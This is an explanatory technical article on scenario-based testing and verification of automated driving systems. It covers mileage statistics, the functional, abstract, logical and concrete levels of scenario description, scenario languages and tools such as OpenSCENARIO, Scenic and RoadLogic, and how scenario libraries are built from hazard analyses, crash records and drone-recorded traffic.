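# Scenario-Based Verification of AI-Driven Vehicles and the Choice of Abstraction Level

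## Why learned driving systems are tested by scenario

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active. With driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control, a person must still watch the road and step in when the software errs. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and responsibility starts to pass from the driver to the vehicle at Level 3. Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues (2020) explain in *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* that safety assessment becomes particularly important from Level 3 onward. A carmaker can no longer count on a person to catch mistakes, so it needs evidence before release that the system drives acceptably on its own.

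Engineers get much of that evidence by running the system through described traffic situations, called scenarios, largely in simulation. They adopted this approach because machine learning made the software hard to check by the usual means, and because checking it on the road would require driving enormous distances.

### From sensors to steering

The older design splits driving into modules. Perception takes camera images, laser range measurements (lidar) and radar returns, and produces a list of road users with their positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Developers typically train perception on data and may write other modules by hand. Because the modules exchange readable quantities, an engineer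 investigating a near miss with a cyclist can check whether the cyclist was missing from the list or had the wrong predicted path.

An end-to-end system replaces this chain with one neural network trained to turn sensor data directly into a trajectory or even steering commands. The network need not produce a list of road users, which makes the near miss harder to explain. Engineers also cannot skip perception and test the planner on a ready-made list.

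Real products can fall between these designs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the company, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, moved toward fewer and larger models. In the company's view, the industry's early collections of separate models for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights had become unmaintainable at scale. Waymo still rejects the pure end-to-end design as a black box. Its cars carry a separate validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo describes that layer as AI-based too, so checking it raises the same problem as checking other learned software.

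### What learning does to verification

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether a system that does so also serves its intended purpose. If a specification requires the car to stop for people on marked crossings, verification would confirm that it does, while validation might reveal that people in the district mostly cross between parked cars. Testing contributes to both. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) takes its definition of testing from ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Under that definition, engineers plan and run tests on an item to check it against its requirements, find anomalies and gain confidence in how it behaves.

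Checking software against a written specification works reasonably well for a conventional brake controller. Engineers write down how quickly the pressure must rise, trace that requirement to particular lines of code, review those lines and run tests that exercise every branch. The first step is impossible for learned perception, because nobody can write a full specification of "pedestrian" in pixels. The input is an array of perhaps millions of numbers, and the specification would have to cover arrays that show a child half hidden by a van, a man carrying a mattress and a woman in a wheelchair at dusk. Developers train on examples because they cannot state a complete rule, so reviewers have none to check the result against.

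Reading the code does not help much either. A neural network's code describes layers of arithmetic, but its behaviour depends on numerical weights fitted to the training data, so the behaviour can change completely while the code stays the same. A reader cannot tell from the code, for example, that the training data contained few wheelchairs. The effects of retraining are also harder to trace than those of an ordinary code edit. When a programmer edits one function, colleagues can often work out which other functions depend on it, but retraining can alter all the weights together, so a change meant to improve the detection of cyclists at night may also shift the response to prams in daylight.

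Neurohr and colleagues point out that scenario-based testing often relies on smoothness, the assumption that a slight change in a situation brings a slight change in the outcome. Under this assumption, a car that brakes in time for a pedestrian 30 metres away should also do so at 31 metres. But learned classifiers can give a wrong answer after a minor change of input, so engineers cannot take smoothness for granted when a test includes perception. They need a further argument before treating a pass in one scenario as evidence about similar ones.

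### The vocabulary of a scenario test

An ADS only has to handle its operational design domain (ODD), the set of road, speed, weather and traffic conditions it was designed for. Within the ODD, a scene is a snapshot of the road, the road users and their states, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes. In a cut-in scenario, for example, the ego vehicle (the one driven by the ADS under test) follows its motorway lane while a car in the next lane pulls ahead and moves in front of it, suddenly shrinking the gap. Scenarios have no agreed length, but in the experience of Riedmaier and colleagues they typically last around ten seconds. A scenario becomes a test case once it has pass and fail criteria, such as a minimum gap.

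Riedmaier and colleagues use a scheme from work on embedded control systems to state exactly the possible ways of checking a system. Let M be a model of the automated vehicle with internal parameters p, U the space of all scenarios in the ODD, and ψ the safety requirements. Φ(M, p, u) is the driving behaviour of M in scenario u.

- Testing picks a finite set of scenarios Û from U and checks whether the behaviour satisfies ψ in each of them.
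- Falsification searches for a single u in U for which Φ(M, p, u) violates ψ.
- Verification, in this scheme, proves that the behaviour satisfies ψ for all of U.

The last item, usually called formal verification, uses "verification" more narrowly than the definition given earlier. It gives a much stronger guarantee than testing or searching for a counterexample. Road traffic can produce infinitely many situations, so a system can pass every test in Û, and a long search can find no counterexample, while an untried u still leads to a crash. Formal verification would cover the untried cases too, but Riedmaier and colleagues note that it does not yet scale to complex systems.

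### How many miles would be enough

Counting crashes over many miles of driving seems to avoid the need to specify good driving in terms of pixels. The count includes every cause of failure as often as it occurs on the road, whether or not an engineer thought of it.

The difficulty is that the worst crashes are rare. If fatal events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). Setting this probability to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the rate after a clean record, λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. If a fleet drives 100 million miles with no deaths, we can therefore be 95% confident that its rate of fatal events is below 3 per 100 million miles.

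That is a weak claim, because human drivers already do better. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, put the fatality rate for January to June 2026 at 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. Bringing 3/n down to that rate takes 3 ÷ (1.02 × 10⁻⁸), or about 294 million miles without a death. The first-half rate may be slightly lower than the full-year rate. The same release gives 1.05 for the first half of 2025, while the full-year rate was 1.10, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). At 1.10, the requirement is about 273 million miles.

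*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this calculation well known. Using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they arrived at 275 million miles, which a hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover. The rate for 2025 is almost the same, so the required mileage is too, but the fleets have grown a great deal. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体, reported that in late October the chief executive of Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, put Waymo's autonomous mileage above 300 million.

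One company has now driven roughly the distance that seemed unattainable in 2016, but the mileage problem remains. The 3/n bound holds only if no fatal event has occurred. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category, and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant finding about them. A single fatal event would raise the numerator from 3 to about 4.7, and the required distance from 294 million to about 465 million miles.

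A system that is as safe as a human driver, or even twice as safe, would also usually fail the clean-record test. Over 294 million miles, an ADS as safe as the average human driver would have three deaths on average, and only a 5% chance of none. An ADS with half the human rate would have about a 22% chance of none. To be fairly sure of passing, the system has to be far better than human. To show a more modest improvement, a developer needs much more driving, so that enough events accumulate to compare two rates. Riedmaier and colleagues cite a figure of 11 billion miles for showing with sufficient confidence that an ADS outperforms American drivers on fatal accidents by a defined factor, and a comparable German estimate of 6.6 billion test kilometres for an automated motorway driving function.

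Assessing more common outcomes takes far fewer miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the areas where it operates is 0.21 crashes causing a serious injury or worse per million miles, and 3/n falls below that rate after about 14 million miles without such a crash. Comparing fleet and human crash rates therefore provides useful evidence about injuries well before it does about deaths. But driverless miles accumulate only after someone has decided to allow the cars on the road without a driver, and that decision needs its own evidence.

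### Old miles and new software

The derivation of 3/n assumed one constant rate over all n miles. A new software release breaks that assumption because the new system has its own, unknown rate. The old system's miles still provide some evidence about the new one if the two behave alike, but with retrained networks that similarity has to be shown.

Restarting the mileage count for every release is impractical. Waymo has said its fleet drives over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million, a single release would take about 73 weeks to reach 294 million miles, and its developers could not fix any known faults in it during that time.

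Waymo instead pools the miles of all its releases in its published crash comparisons, because it says splitting them would reduce statistical power. It points out that studies of automatic emergency braking likewise group several manufacturers. Pooling is a reasonable way to estimate how the service as a whole has affected crash rates so far, and recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown. Waymo assesses the safety of the next release separately, by evaluating each candidate against acceptance criteria before deployment. Scenarios are useful here because engineers can run the old and new software through identical situations overnight, which is impossible with miles driven on public roads.

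### PEGASUS and the turn to scenarios

Riedmaier and colleagues review several other ways to avoid billions of test miles. Function-based testing, long used for driver assistance, defines what a function must do and checks it in a few fixed tests. It fails for an ADS because nobody can list the required functions for every conceivable situation. Manufacturers may also tune their cars to a small published set of tests. In shadow mode, the new software runs passively in ordinary cars and engineers examine what it would have done. This doesn't show how other road users would have responded to the software, because they reacted to the human driver. If the software had braked, for example, the car behind might have braked too. A staged introduction starts on a short stretch of road, in good visibility and with a trained safety driver, then widens the ODD step by step. Riedmaier and colleagues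 consider this promising for driverless service in a selected downtown area but unsuitable for a Level 5 vehicle, which has to drive everywhere.

The German research project PEGASUS developed the alternative to distance-based testing that became the common reference. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) describes it as a systematic method for highly automated driving functions, developed because distance-based testing is impractical. The paper also recounts an earlier statistical argument known as the "approval-trap". According to this argument, established test methods had relied on a human driver as backup, and proving superior safety without one would take billions of test kilometres. PEGASUS divided the driving environment into layers: the road itself, traffic infrastructure such as signs, temporary changes such as roadworks,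 moving objects, the weather and, in the six-layer version, digital information. Engineers build scenarios from these layers, describe them at several levels of detail, from plain language to exact values, and explore them in simulation, on proving grounds and in field tests.

A scenario catalogue reduces the testing needed by leaving out the long stretches of a typical motorway journey in which little happens. It can also leave out uninformative events, such as a cut-in by a faster car far ahead. Large projects in Japan and Singapore have taken the same approach.

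Distance testing samples situations as often as they occur, so its result is already a rate, such as crashes per mile. Scenario testing yields a verdict on each situation, and even a thousand passes can't be converted into a crash rate until someone establishes how often each situation arises and which situations the catalogue lacks. Riedmaier and colleagues call the single verdict microscopic and the statement about overall risk macroscopic, and they count getting from one to the other among the key challenges of the approach. Neurohr and colleagues warn that a catalogue that was complete when engineers compiled it can be incomplete by the time the cars are on the road, because new kinds of vehicle appear, rules change and people adapt their driving to the automated cars around them.

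### Three places where detail goes missing

An abstraction is a description that leaves out detail and so covers many specific cases. Scenario-based verification uses abstraction for three purposes, and the cut-in shows how they differ.

Describing a scenario with a few parameters makes the set of cases, U, small enough to search. "A car cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle" covers countless events, but an engineer can reduce it to a gap, two speeds and a duration. If the description has no parameter for a wet road or a dirty lens, the tests will not cover those conditions, whatever values the engineer chooses.

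To simulate a scenario, engineers must decide how to model the vehicle and its world, the M in the scheme above. They can give the planner the cutting-in car's exact position, which takes little compute and lets them run very many variations, or they can generate camera and lidar data from which the system must detect the car. If the system passes when given the exact position, that is evidence about its planning, but not about whether its perception would have noticed the car in time.

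To make a proof possible, engineers simplify M much further, perhaps to a point mass with a maximum braking force and a reaction time, so that one proof can cover every cut-in within stated limits. The result is stronger than any number of test runs could provide, but it holds on the road only if the simplified model allows everything that the real car and traffic can do. This is hard to establish for a car steered by a trained network.

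## Four levels of scenario description, from plain language to exact values

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposes one level of scenario description for each phase of the ISO 26262 development process, because no single notation can meet the needs of every phase. At the start, experts imagine what could go wrong and rate each hazard, so they need natural language with an agreed vocabulary. Later, engineers turn a requirement such as "keep a safe distance" into metres, and they need to know the range of speeds and road shapes over which it must hold. At the end, testers must be able to repeat a situation exactly, so every quantity needs a single value.

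A functional scenario describes the situation in ordinary language. A logical scenario expresses that description as quantities and gives each a range, to which engineers can add a probability distribution or a condition linking two quantities. A concrete scenario picks one value from each range, and only a concrete scenario can run. In the paper's example, a car follows a truck round a motorway bend. At the logical level, "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's.

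In 2021 Christian Neurohr and colleagues added a fourth level, the abstract scenario, between the functional and the logical. An abstract scenario is machine-readable and consists of constraints that a run must satisfy. It is declarative, meaning that it specifies what has to happen but not how, whereas logical and concrete scenarios are imperative and give the simulator instructions to carry out. City driving was much of the reason for adding the level. In *TSC2CARLA*, Borchers, Koopmann and colleagues expect the number of logical scenarios needed to cover an ODD to grow exponentially with the ODD's complexity.

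ASAM, an association that publishes data formats for the car industry, uses all four levels in its scenario language OpenSCENARIO DSL. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction* also gives an exact rule for deciding which of two scenarios is more abstract. Scenario B abstracts scenario A if B permits every case that A permits. "An emergency vehicle cuts in" therefore abstracts "a police car cuts in", although both are at the abstract level. If each scenario permits cases that the other does not, the rule does not rank them.

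### One cut-in, written four ways

In the table, *e* is the ego vehicle and *o* the other vehicle. The sign ∧ means "and", and ◇ means "at some later time".

| Level | The motorway cut-in |
| --- | --- |
| Functional | On a motorway, a car moves from the next lane into the ego vehicle's lane, ahead of it. |
| Abstract | next_lane(o, e) ∧ ◇( same_lane(o, e) ∧ ahead(o, e) ) |
| Logical | Ego speed 25–35 m/s; other vehicle's speed 15–35 m/s; gap 5–60 m; lane-change time 2–6 s |
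| Concrete | Ego speed 30 m/s; other vehicle's speed 22 m/s; gap 20 m; lane-change time 4 s |

The gap is the distance from the ego vehicle's front bumper to the other car's rear bumper when the lane change begins. In the concrete case, the ego vehicle closes in at 8 m/s, so without braking it would hit the other car after 2.5 seconds, when that car is more than halfway across. To avoid a collision, it must brake at a minimum of 8² ÷ (2 × 20) = 1.6 m/s² if it reacts at once, or at least about 2.7 m/s² if it waits a second. Both rates are moderate, so a competent system should pass.

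Turning the sentence into a formula takes judgement, and ASAM notes that this step often depends on the user's experience or subjective interpretation. Some developers now use language models for part of this work. *OSC2Runner* (2026) lists several systems that use models such as GPT-4 to write scenario scripts from natural language.

Replacing the formula with the four ranges rules out many possible manoeuvres. In the logical version, the other car starts ahead, holds its speed and drifts across evenly. The formula also covers a car that comes from behind, brakes halfway across, or hesitates and tries again. Neurohr and Möhlmann (2022), in *Scenario-based Verification and Validation of Automated Transportation Systems*, make the same point with a car that hits an obstacle. Their logical version must specify a width for each lane, between 3 and 3.75 metres, while their abstract version leaves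 open the shape of the road, the weather and any other traffic.

Anything left out of a logical scenario is therefore absent from its runs, while the runs of an abstract scenario may or may not include it. For example, an abstract scenario that does not mention rain permits both wet and dry roads, which helps the tester only if some of the runs drawn from it are wet.

The logical version also contains runs that are not cut-ins. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 35 m/s, the other car at 15 m/s, and the gap is 5 metres. If both cars are 4.5 metres long and the ego vehicle keeps its speed, it is completely past the other car after 0.7 seconds. Even the quickest lane change takes 2 seconds, so the other car ends up behind. By ASAM's rule, the formula does not abstract these four ranges as they stand, because they permit runs that the formula forbids. ASAM also warns that some combinations of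 speed, distance and duration in a logical scenario may be physically impossible. Engineers can remove such cases with a condition linking the parameters, which Menzel and colleagues' definition explicitly allows.

### The levels as mathematics

People building scenario languages interpreted the verbal definitions in different ways. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with mathematical definitions for the three machine-readable levels.

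A concrete scenario is a map C from a stretch of time T to the set of scenes S, so that C(t) is the scene at time t. The map must be piecewise continuous, meaning it can jump only at isolated moments. In the paper's example, a scene consists of one car's position and velocity in the plane. The car starts at (−50, 100) and moves at a constant velocity of (10, −5) for 20 seconds, which gives C(t) = (−50 + 10t, 100 − 5t, 10, −5).

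This map describes a finished run. The ego vehicle's path is unknown until the system under test has driven it. The paper therefore separates the trajectory-level concrete scenario, which is the complete record, from the attribute-level one, which fixes the starting conditions but does not specify the models that move the vehicles. The four numbers in the last row of the table belong to an attribute-level scenario. Two software releases could start from them and produce different trajectories, so testers can use the scenario to compare releases.

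A logical scenario is a map L from a parameter space X to concrete scenarios. For the cut-in, X is the box [25, 35] × [15, 35] × [5, 60] × [2, 6]. Once engineers have fixed a model for every vehicle, each point x in X yields exactly one run, L(x).

An abstract scenario consists of a formula λ and a world model ω₁, …, ωₙ. The formula is written in a temporal logic, whose statements can refer to later moments. The world model contains further formulas about what the road users can do, such as how hard a car can accelerate. The abstract scenario represents every concrete scenario that satisfies λ and all the ω. In the paper's example, λ requires the car to start as before and eventually either reach (150, 0) at its original velocity or stand still at (0, 0). Run C qualifies because it reaches (150, 0) after 20 seconds. So does any run that ends with the car stopped at (0, 0), whatever route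 it takes.

The world model has a large effect on what an abstract scenario covers. Without one, a car that instantly jumps sideways would satisfy the cut-in formula. And if the world model doesn't include rain, leaving the weather unconstrained won't add scenarios with wet roads.

### Three theorems about logical and abstract scenarios

Neurohr and colleagues compare the two kinds of description with three theorems, for which they give proof sketches.

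According to the first theorem, some abstract scenarios have no logical equivalent. For example, a formula can let a brake light be on or off at every instant, independently of every other instant. Each course of events is then a function from the real numbers to {0, 1}, and there are more such functions than real numbers. A logical scenario has finitely many real-valued parameters, so it can distinguish only as many courses of events as there are real numbers. As the authors point out, the argument fails when time advances in steps, as it does in computer simulations. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own requirement of piecewise continuity, because a brake light that switches only at isolated moments has no more possible courses of events than there are real numbers.

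Conversely, the second theorem shows that for any logical scenario, some temporal logic can express an equivalent abstract scenario. The proof treats the choice of parameters as a branching at the start, after which each branch follows the vehicle models without splitting again.

The third theorem concerns the length of the description. If the other car can either hold its speed or brake at each of n time steps, there are 2ⁿ possible histories, which is more than a million for twenty steps. An abstract scenario covers all of them by leaving the car's speed unconstrained, so its formula stays equally short for any n. A deterministic model produces only one history from a given starting point, so a logical scenario needs either 2ⁿ models or a single model with a 2ⁿ-valued parameter that sets the other car's choice at every step.

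The significance of this result depends on how one measures length. The theorem's measure is the number of values in the parameter space, but an engineer could write the same choices as n yes-or-no parameters, which takes n lines.

The paper's appendix has a more persuasive example. On a rural road with one lane each way, three cars are stuck behind a tractor while two cars approach from the other direction. The abstract scenario has three phases: the three cars begin behind the tractor, then anything may happen, and finally they are ahead of it and the oncoming cars have gone past. The three cars can overtake in 3! orders and finish in 3! orders, and the oncoming cars can be distributed among the gaps in 10 ways, which makes 6 × 6 × 10 = 360 combinations before speeds and distances are chosen. To write this as a logical scenario, an engineer would have to build models that can carry out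 every combination and parameters that select each one. The appendix describes this as practically impossible even for five cars. It adds that whoever generates runs from the abstract scenario still has to handle the same complexity.

They think abstract and logical scenarios are probably equally expressive for all practical purposes, and that the real difference is the effort of writing them. ASAM, however, states that no finite set of logical scenarios can replace an abstract one, because locations, speeds and delays have infinitely many combinations. Much of the disagreement comes from what each side holds fixed. On one stretch of road with a known set of vehicles, a sufficiently rich logical scenario can replace an abstract one. But an abstract scenario can also leave open the choice of road and the number of vehicles, whereas a logical scenario has a fixed number of parameters.

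### Easy to sample or easy to recognise

Drawing runs from a logical scenario is trivial. The computer picks a value for each parameter and starts the simulation, and according to Neurohr and colleagues it can usually generate thousands of concrete scenarios in seconds. (Which values are worth picking is a harder problem, and has its own section.)

To draw a run from an abstract scenario, the computer has to find trajectories that satisfy every constraint. For some logics no algorithm can do this in general, so tool builders use restricted versions for which one exists. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a mixture of logical and arithmetical conditions. Putze, de Graaff and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes*, used one to generate runs of a left turn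 across oncoming traffic. Restarting the solver with a new random seed for every run gave the most varied collection but took more than four days, or about three minutes per run. A method that reuses earlier work and blocks the solutions already found took about seven hours. Sampling a logical scenario is faster, but some of the difference is only apparent, because the solver produces complete trajectories while a sampled logical scenario still has to be run in a simulator.

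Variety is also hard to achieve. In Borchers and colleagues' earlier experiment on the same left turn, restarting the solver produced 2,000 solutions, of which only nine differed in the vehicles' paths. Putze and colleagues traced this to a software bug, and once it was fixed, the worst method became the best. Coarse discretisation can make the solver fail altogether. With three-second time steps, it found no solution to a 24-second overtaking scenario because the steps were too coarse to represent the manoeuvre.

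Engineers also can't easily tell what share of an abstract scenario their runs have covered. Borchers and colleagues tried the simplest case they could, two cars on one road for two time steps. After nine days, the solver had found about 17 million solutions and ruled out less than 1% of the theoretically possible combinations of conditions.

Abstract scenarios are better suited to monitoring, which means deciding whether a recorded drive is an instance of the scenario. To find cut-ins in a week of recordings, a program can check each one against the formula, which requires the car to be in the next lane and later ahead in the same lane. With the logical version, the program would have to find values of the four parameters, and perhaps a driver model, that reproduce the recorded trajectories. No set of values exactly matches a real driver who slows slightly while changing lanes. Neurohr and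 colleagues warn that when the model is unknown, the task can become as complex as solving a non-linear partial differential equation. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026), which covers finding scenarios in recordings made from a moving car, also defines abstract scenarios in temporal logic.

Abstract scenarios can also be analysed without being run. Suppose one requirement says the ego vehicle must restore a certain gap within three seconds of a cut-in, and another limits how hard it may brake. A consistency check can show that no car could satisfy both if the cut-in is close enough. *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024) covers requirements of this kind, in which one observed pattern must be followed by another. Checking logical scenarios in the same way would require analysing the vehicle models themselves,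 and many notations for logical scenarios lack the exact semantics for this. Researchers have also used traffic logics to prove manoeuvres safe, which the section on proof covers.

Despite these advantages, Putze and colleagues report that the vast majority of scenario-based approaches still rely on logical scenarios.

### Four languages

| Language | What the engineer writes | How runs come about |
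| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenSCENARIO XML | Triggers and actions, with optional parameter ranges | The simulator carries out the instructions |
| OpenSCENARIO DSL | Constraints on actors, roads and phases, or exact values | Left to the tool |
| Scenic | A program with random choices and requirements | Random draws, rejecting those that break a requirement |
| Traffic Sequence Charts | Pictures of successive situations | A solver searches for trajectories |

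OpenSCENARIO XML describes a scenario as a storyboard. In version 1.4.0, which ASAM released in May 2026, the storyboard contains acts that begin when a condition holds, such as a certain distance to the vehicle ahead. Events within them determine when each action happens. In the cut-in, the other car would change lanes over four seconds once the gap reaches 20 metres. A separate file can turn the fixed values into ranges. With the step widths described in ASAM's *Parameter value distribution file*, an engineer could vary both speeds in steps of 1 m/s, the gap in steps of 5 metres and the duration in steps of 1 second, which produces 11 × 21 × 12 × 5 = 13,860 concrete scenarios. Neurohr and colleagues note that the standard adopted ranges but not conditions between them, such as "slower than the ego vehicle". ASAM's *OpenSCENARIO XML* (2026) cautions that different simulators will not necessarily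 give the same results, even for a fully specified file.

ASAM develops OpenSCENARIO DSL in parallel with the XML format and, despite its name, the DSL is not a newer version of that format. ASAM's *OpenSCENARIO DSL* (2026) recommends XML for predictable, highly precise scenarios and the DSL for large-scale verification. In the DSL, an engineer can combine small scenarios in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives, and can describe a road by its properties, such as "at least two lanes", without naming a map. The DSL can express concrete and logical scenarios as well as abstract ones. The standard does not prescribe how a tool should find runs that satisfy an abstract scenario.

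*Scenic* (Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a probabilistic programming language of the same name, in which a program defines a probability distribution over scenes. The user can add hard requirements, which every scene must satisfy, and soft ones, which the program enforces only with a stated probability. A later version, described in *Scenic* (2020), also specifies how road users behave over time. *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020) includes a cut-in where the other car follows its lane until its distance to the ego vehicle falls to a trigger value, and then moves over.

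This mixture makes Scenic hard to place among the four levels. Neurohr and colleagues class it as an abstract scenario language because of its constraints, while others class it as operational because its programs specify how each road user acts. Scenic samples scenes at random, so if the requirements are tight, every draw may violate them and the program never finds a valid scene even though one exists. Scenic can also be used for monitoring, at least for snapshots. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) uses its programs to search labelled recordings for matching scenes.

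Traffic Sequence Charts, developed largely by the researchers now at DLR, look like a comic strip. Each panel shows cars, lanes and people, and their placement has an exact logical meaning. Drawing one car to the left of another means that its whole outline is to the left of the other's, but the distance between them on the page means nothing unless the engineer adds a distance line. A hatched panel means anything may happen. The cut-in would need a panel with the two cars in neighbouring lanes, a hatched panel, and one with the other car in front. Engineers, lawyers and traffic psychologists can discuss the picture, and software translates it into a formula for the solver. Unlike Scenic, the charts don't need a simulator to generate trajectories or check consistency.

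### From a declarative description to a running simulation

*OSC2Runner* still describes translating OpenSCENARIO DSL's declarative logic into continuous simulation as a bottleneck. Commercial tools can do this, and in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) built what they believe is the first open-source tool for it. In their main example, an overtaking manoeuvre, the first car starts 10 to 20 metres behind the second in the same lane. It moves one lane to the left, passes the second car, and finishes in that car's lane, 5 to 10 metres in front.

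RoadLogic first converts this text into an automaton, a diagram of phases with a condition on each transition. It then plans on a coarse grid whose cells are one metre long and one lane wide, with time divided into steps of, for example, one second. The planner uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for a set of facts consistent with all the rules. Some rules come from the scenario, while general rules let a car cross at most one lane per step, keep speeds within limits, and maintain a minimum distance between vehicles. The solver tries longer and longer plans until one meets all the scenario's conditions.

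The resulting plan is a list of waypoints, which is too jerky for a real car. RoadLogic passes it to FrenetiX, a motion planner that steers each simulated vehicle smoothly from one waypoint to the next. A monitor then checks the recorded trajectories against the original automaton, so the same abstract description is used both to generate a run and to recognise it. If the trajectories do not match, RoadLogic discards the run and makes a new plan.

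Bartocci and colleagues tested the tool on seven descriptions covering car-following, lane changes, avoiding an obstacle and four kinds of overtaking. In the basic mode they generated ten simulations of each, and all 70 satisfied their descriptions. Most took minutes, and the simulation itself usually accounted for most of that time. But the runs closely resembled one another, because the solver tends to produce a new plan by altering the last step of the previous one. To get more variety, the team sampled starting distances and other parameters at random, in effect putting parameter ranges back into the abstract scenarios, and generated 50 simulations of each description. These runs varied considerably more, but some no longer satisfied the description and others timed out, most often when the car being overtaken had to stay in its lane.

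One run satisfied every line of the overtaking description without being an overtaking manoeuvre. The first car pulled out to the left, and the second car then moved left too and ended up behind it. The description did not require the second car to stay in its lane. The cut-in formula in the table has the same flaw, since it is also true when the ego vehicle changes lanes and moves in behind the other car. Bartocci and colleagues see such surprises as a useful way to discover unforeseen situations, but these surprises are also specification errors, and a tester would be wrong to count that run as an overtaking test.

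RoadLogic's evaluation covers only a fragment of the language, few vehicles and motorway-like roads. All vehicles start from a standstill, so they would have to accelerate before a cut-in at 30 m/s. The minimum-distance rule keeps the plans plausible but also excludes the tightest cut-ins, which a tester may want most. FrenetiX drove every vehicle, so the experiments measured how well RoadLogic produces scenarios and did not test a separate driving system. An ADS in the ego vehicle might not follow the plan. If it slows early and leaves the other car plenty of room, the monitor may report that the intended scenario never took place, even though the system drove well.

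## Where scenario libraries come from and how their coverage is measured

A scenario language lets engineers describe a cut-in precisely, but they still have to decide which situations to describe. They store the scenarios in a scenario library for testing. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek et al., 2023) sorts the methods for filling a library by their input and output. Experts can write scenarios at any level of abstraction. Programs that search recorded traffic mostly return concrete scenarios, which engineers can group into logical ones. Other programs vary an existing scenario or create a new sequence of events.

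### Hazard analysis and crash records

Experts can start by asking how the system could cause harm. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers list the system's control actions and consider what would happen if the system omitted an action, mistimed it or took it when it should not. For the cut-in, late braking is an obvious danger. The engineers then look for causes, such as a low sun that hides a white car from the camera. They add a white car cutting in against a low sun to the library. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking down, calls such a cause a triggering condition and requires developers to identify these conditions. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander note in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) that STPA can produce a very large number of scenarios, but only a small portion are edge cases.

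Hazard analysis can identify situations that nobody has recorded, but only if someone on the team thinks of them. It also doesn't measure how often a situation occurs, such as a white car cutting in against a low sun.

Scenarios can be built from records of real crashes. The Crash Injury Research Engineering Network (CIREN), a database run by NHTSA, holds 2,538 cases with written summaries and sketches. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) reproduce one case in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*. On a two-lane road, the driver of an eastbound Chevrolet fell asleep, drifted over the centre line and hit a westbound Volkswagen. An engineer can put the ego vehicle in the Volkswagen's place and test whether it would get out of the way. The summary describes the road, the weather and where both cars came to rest, but not their speeds, which the engineer has to supply.

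These databases also contain only situations that ended badly for human drivers. A type of cut-in that attentive people always handle will rarely appear in crash records, even if a learned perception system would fail to detect the car cutting in.

### From a drone video to a test file

Recorded traffic includes encounters that ended safely. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), by Tenbrock, König and colleagues, shows each step in turning a recording into a runnable test. The team wanted realistic values for the cut-in and braking tests in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping. The regulation describes these tests in words and lets the manufacturer and the testing body choose most of the values.

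The values come from highD, a set of vehicle trajectories recorded on German motorways. In 2017 and 2018, a drone filmed stretches of just over 400 metres at six sites around Cologne. The 16 hours of video show about 110,000 vehicles, which together drove about 44,500 kilometres. Drivers don't notice a drone, but a measurement car with a lidar on its roof might change how they behave.

A program treats each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle and searches the trajectories around it for events such as a lane change or hard braking. If a vehicle moves from an adjacent lane into the ego vehicle's lane, the program classifies this as a cut-in. It discards any cut-in whose beginning or end lies outside the picture, because the driver might have abandoned the manoeuvre or continued across another lane.

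The program then records both vehicles' speeds, the gap between them and the other vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, all at the moment the sideways movement begins. It also records how far that vehicle travels during the lane change and its speed at the end. These parameters go into an OpenSCENARIO template. The simulation starts five seconds before the manoeuvre so that the system under test has time to initialise.

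Most of the recordings were unsuitable for this regulation, which at the time limited the system to 60 km/h, because most traffic at the six sites drove at 100 to 130 km/h. Tenbrock and colleagues kept only scenarios in which the ego vehicle started below 70 km/h, and kept braking scenarios only if the vehicle ahead also decelerated at more than 2 m/s². That left 136 cut-ins and 38 braking scenarios. Eight of the cut-ins began with a gap of less than 5 metres.

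Replaying the files showed how the parameterised manoeuvres differed from the real ones. The template models every lane change as a sine curve, and the simulated cars deviated sideways from the real ones by 0.40 metres on average (root mean square error). The simulated lane changes also tended to be slightly less aggressive, which makes the test easier. For braking, the average speed error was 4.49 km/h, mainly because some drivers had braked in steps, which the template's smooth curve cannot reproduce.

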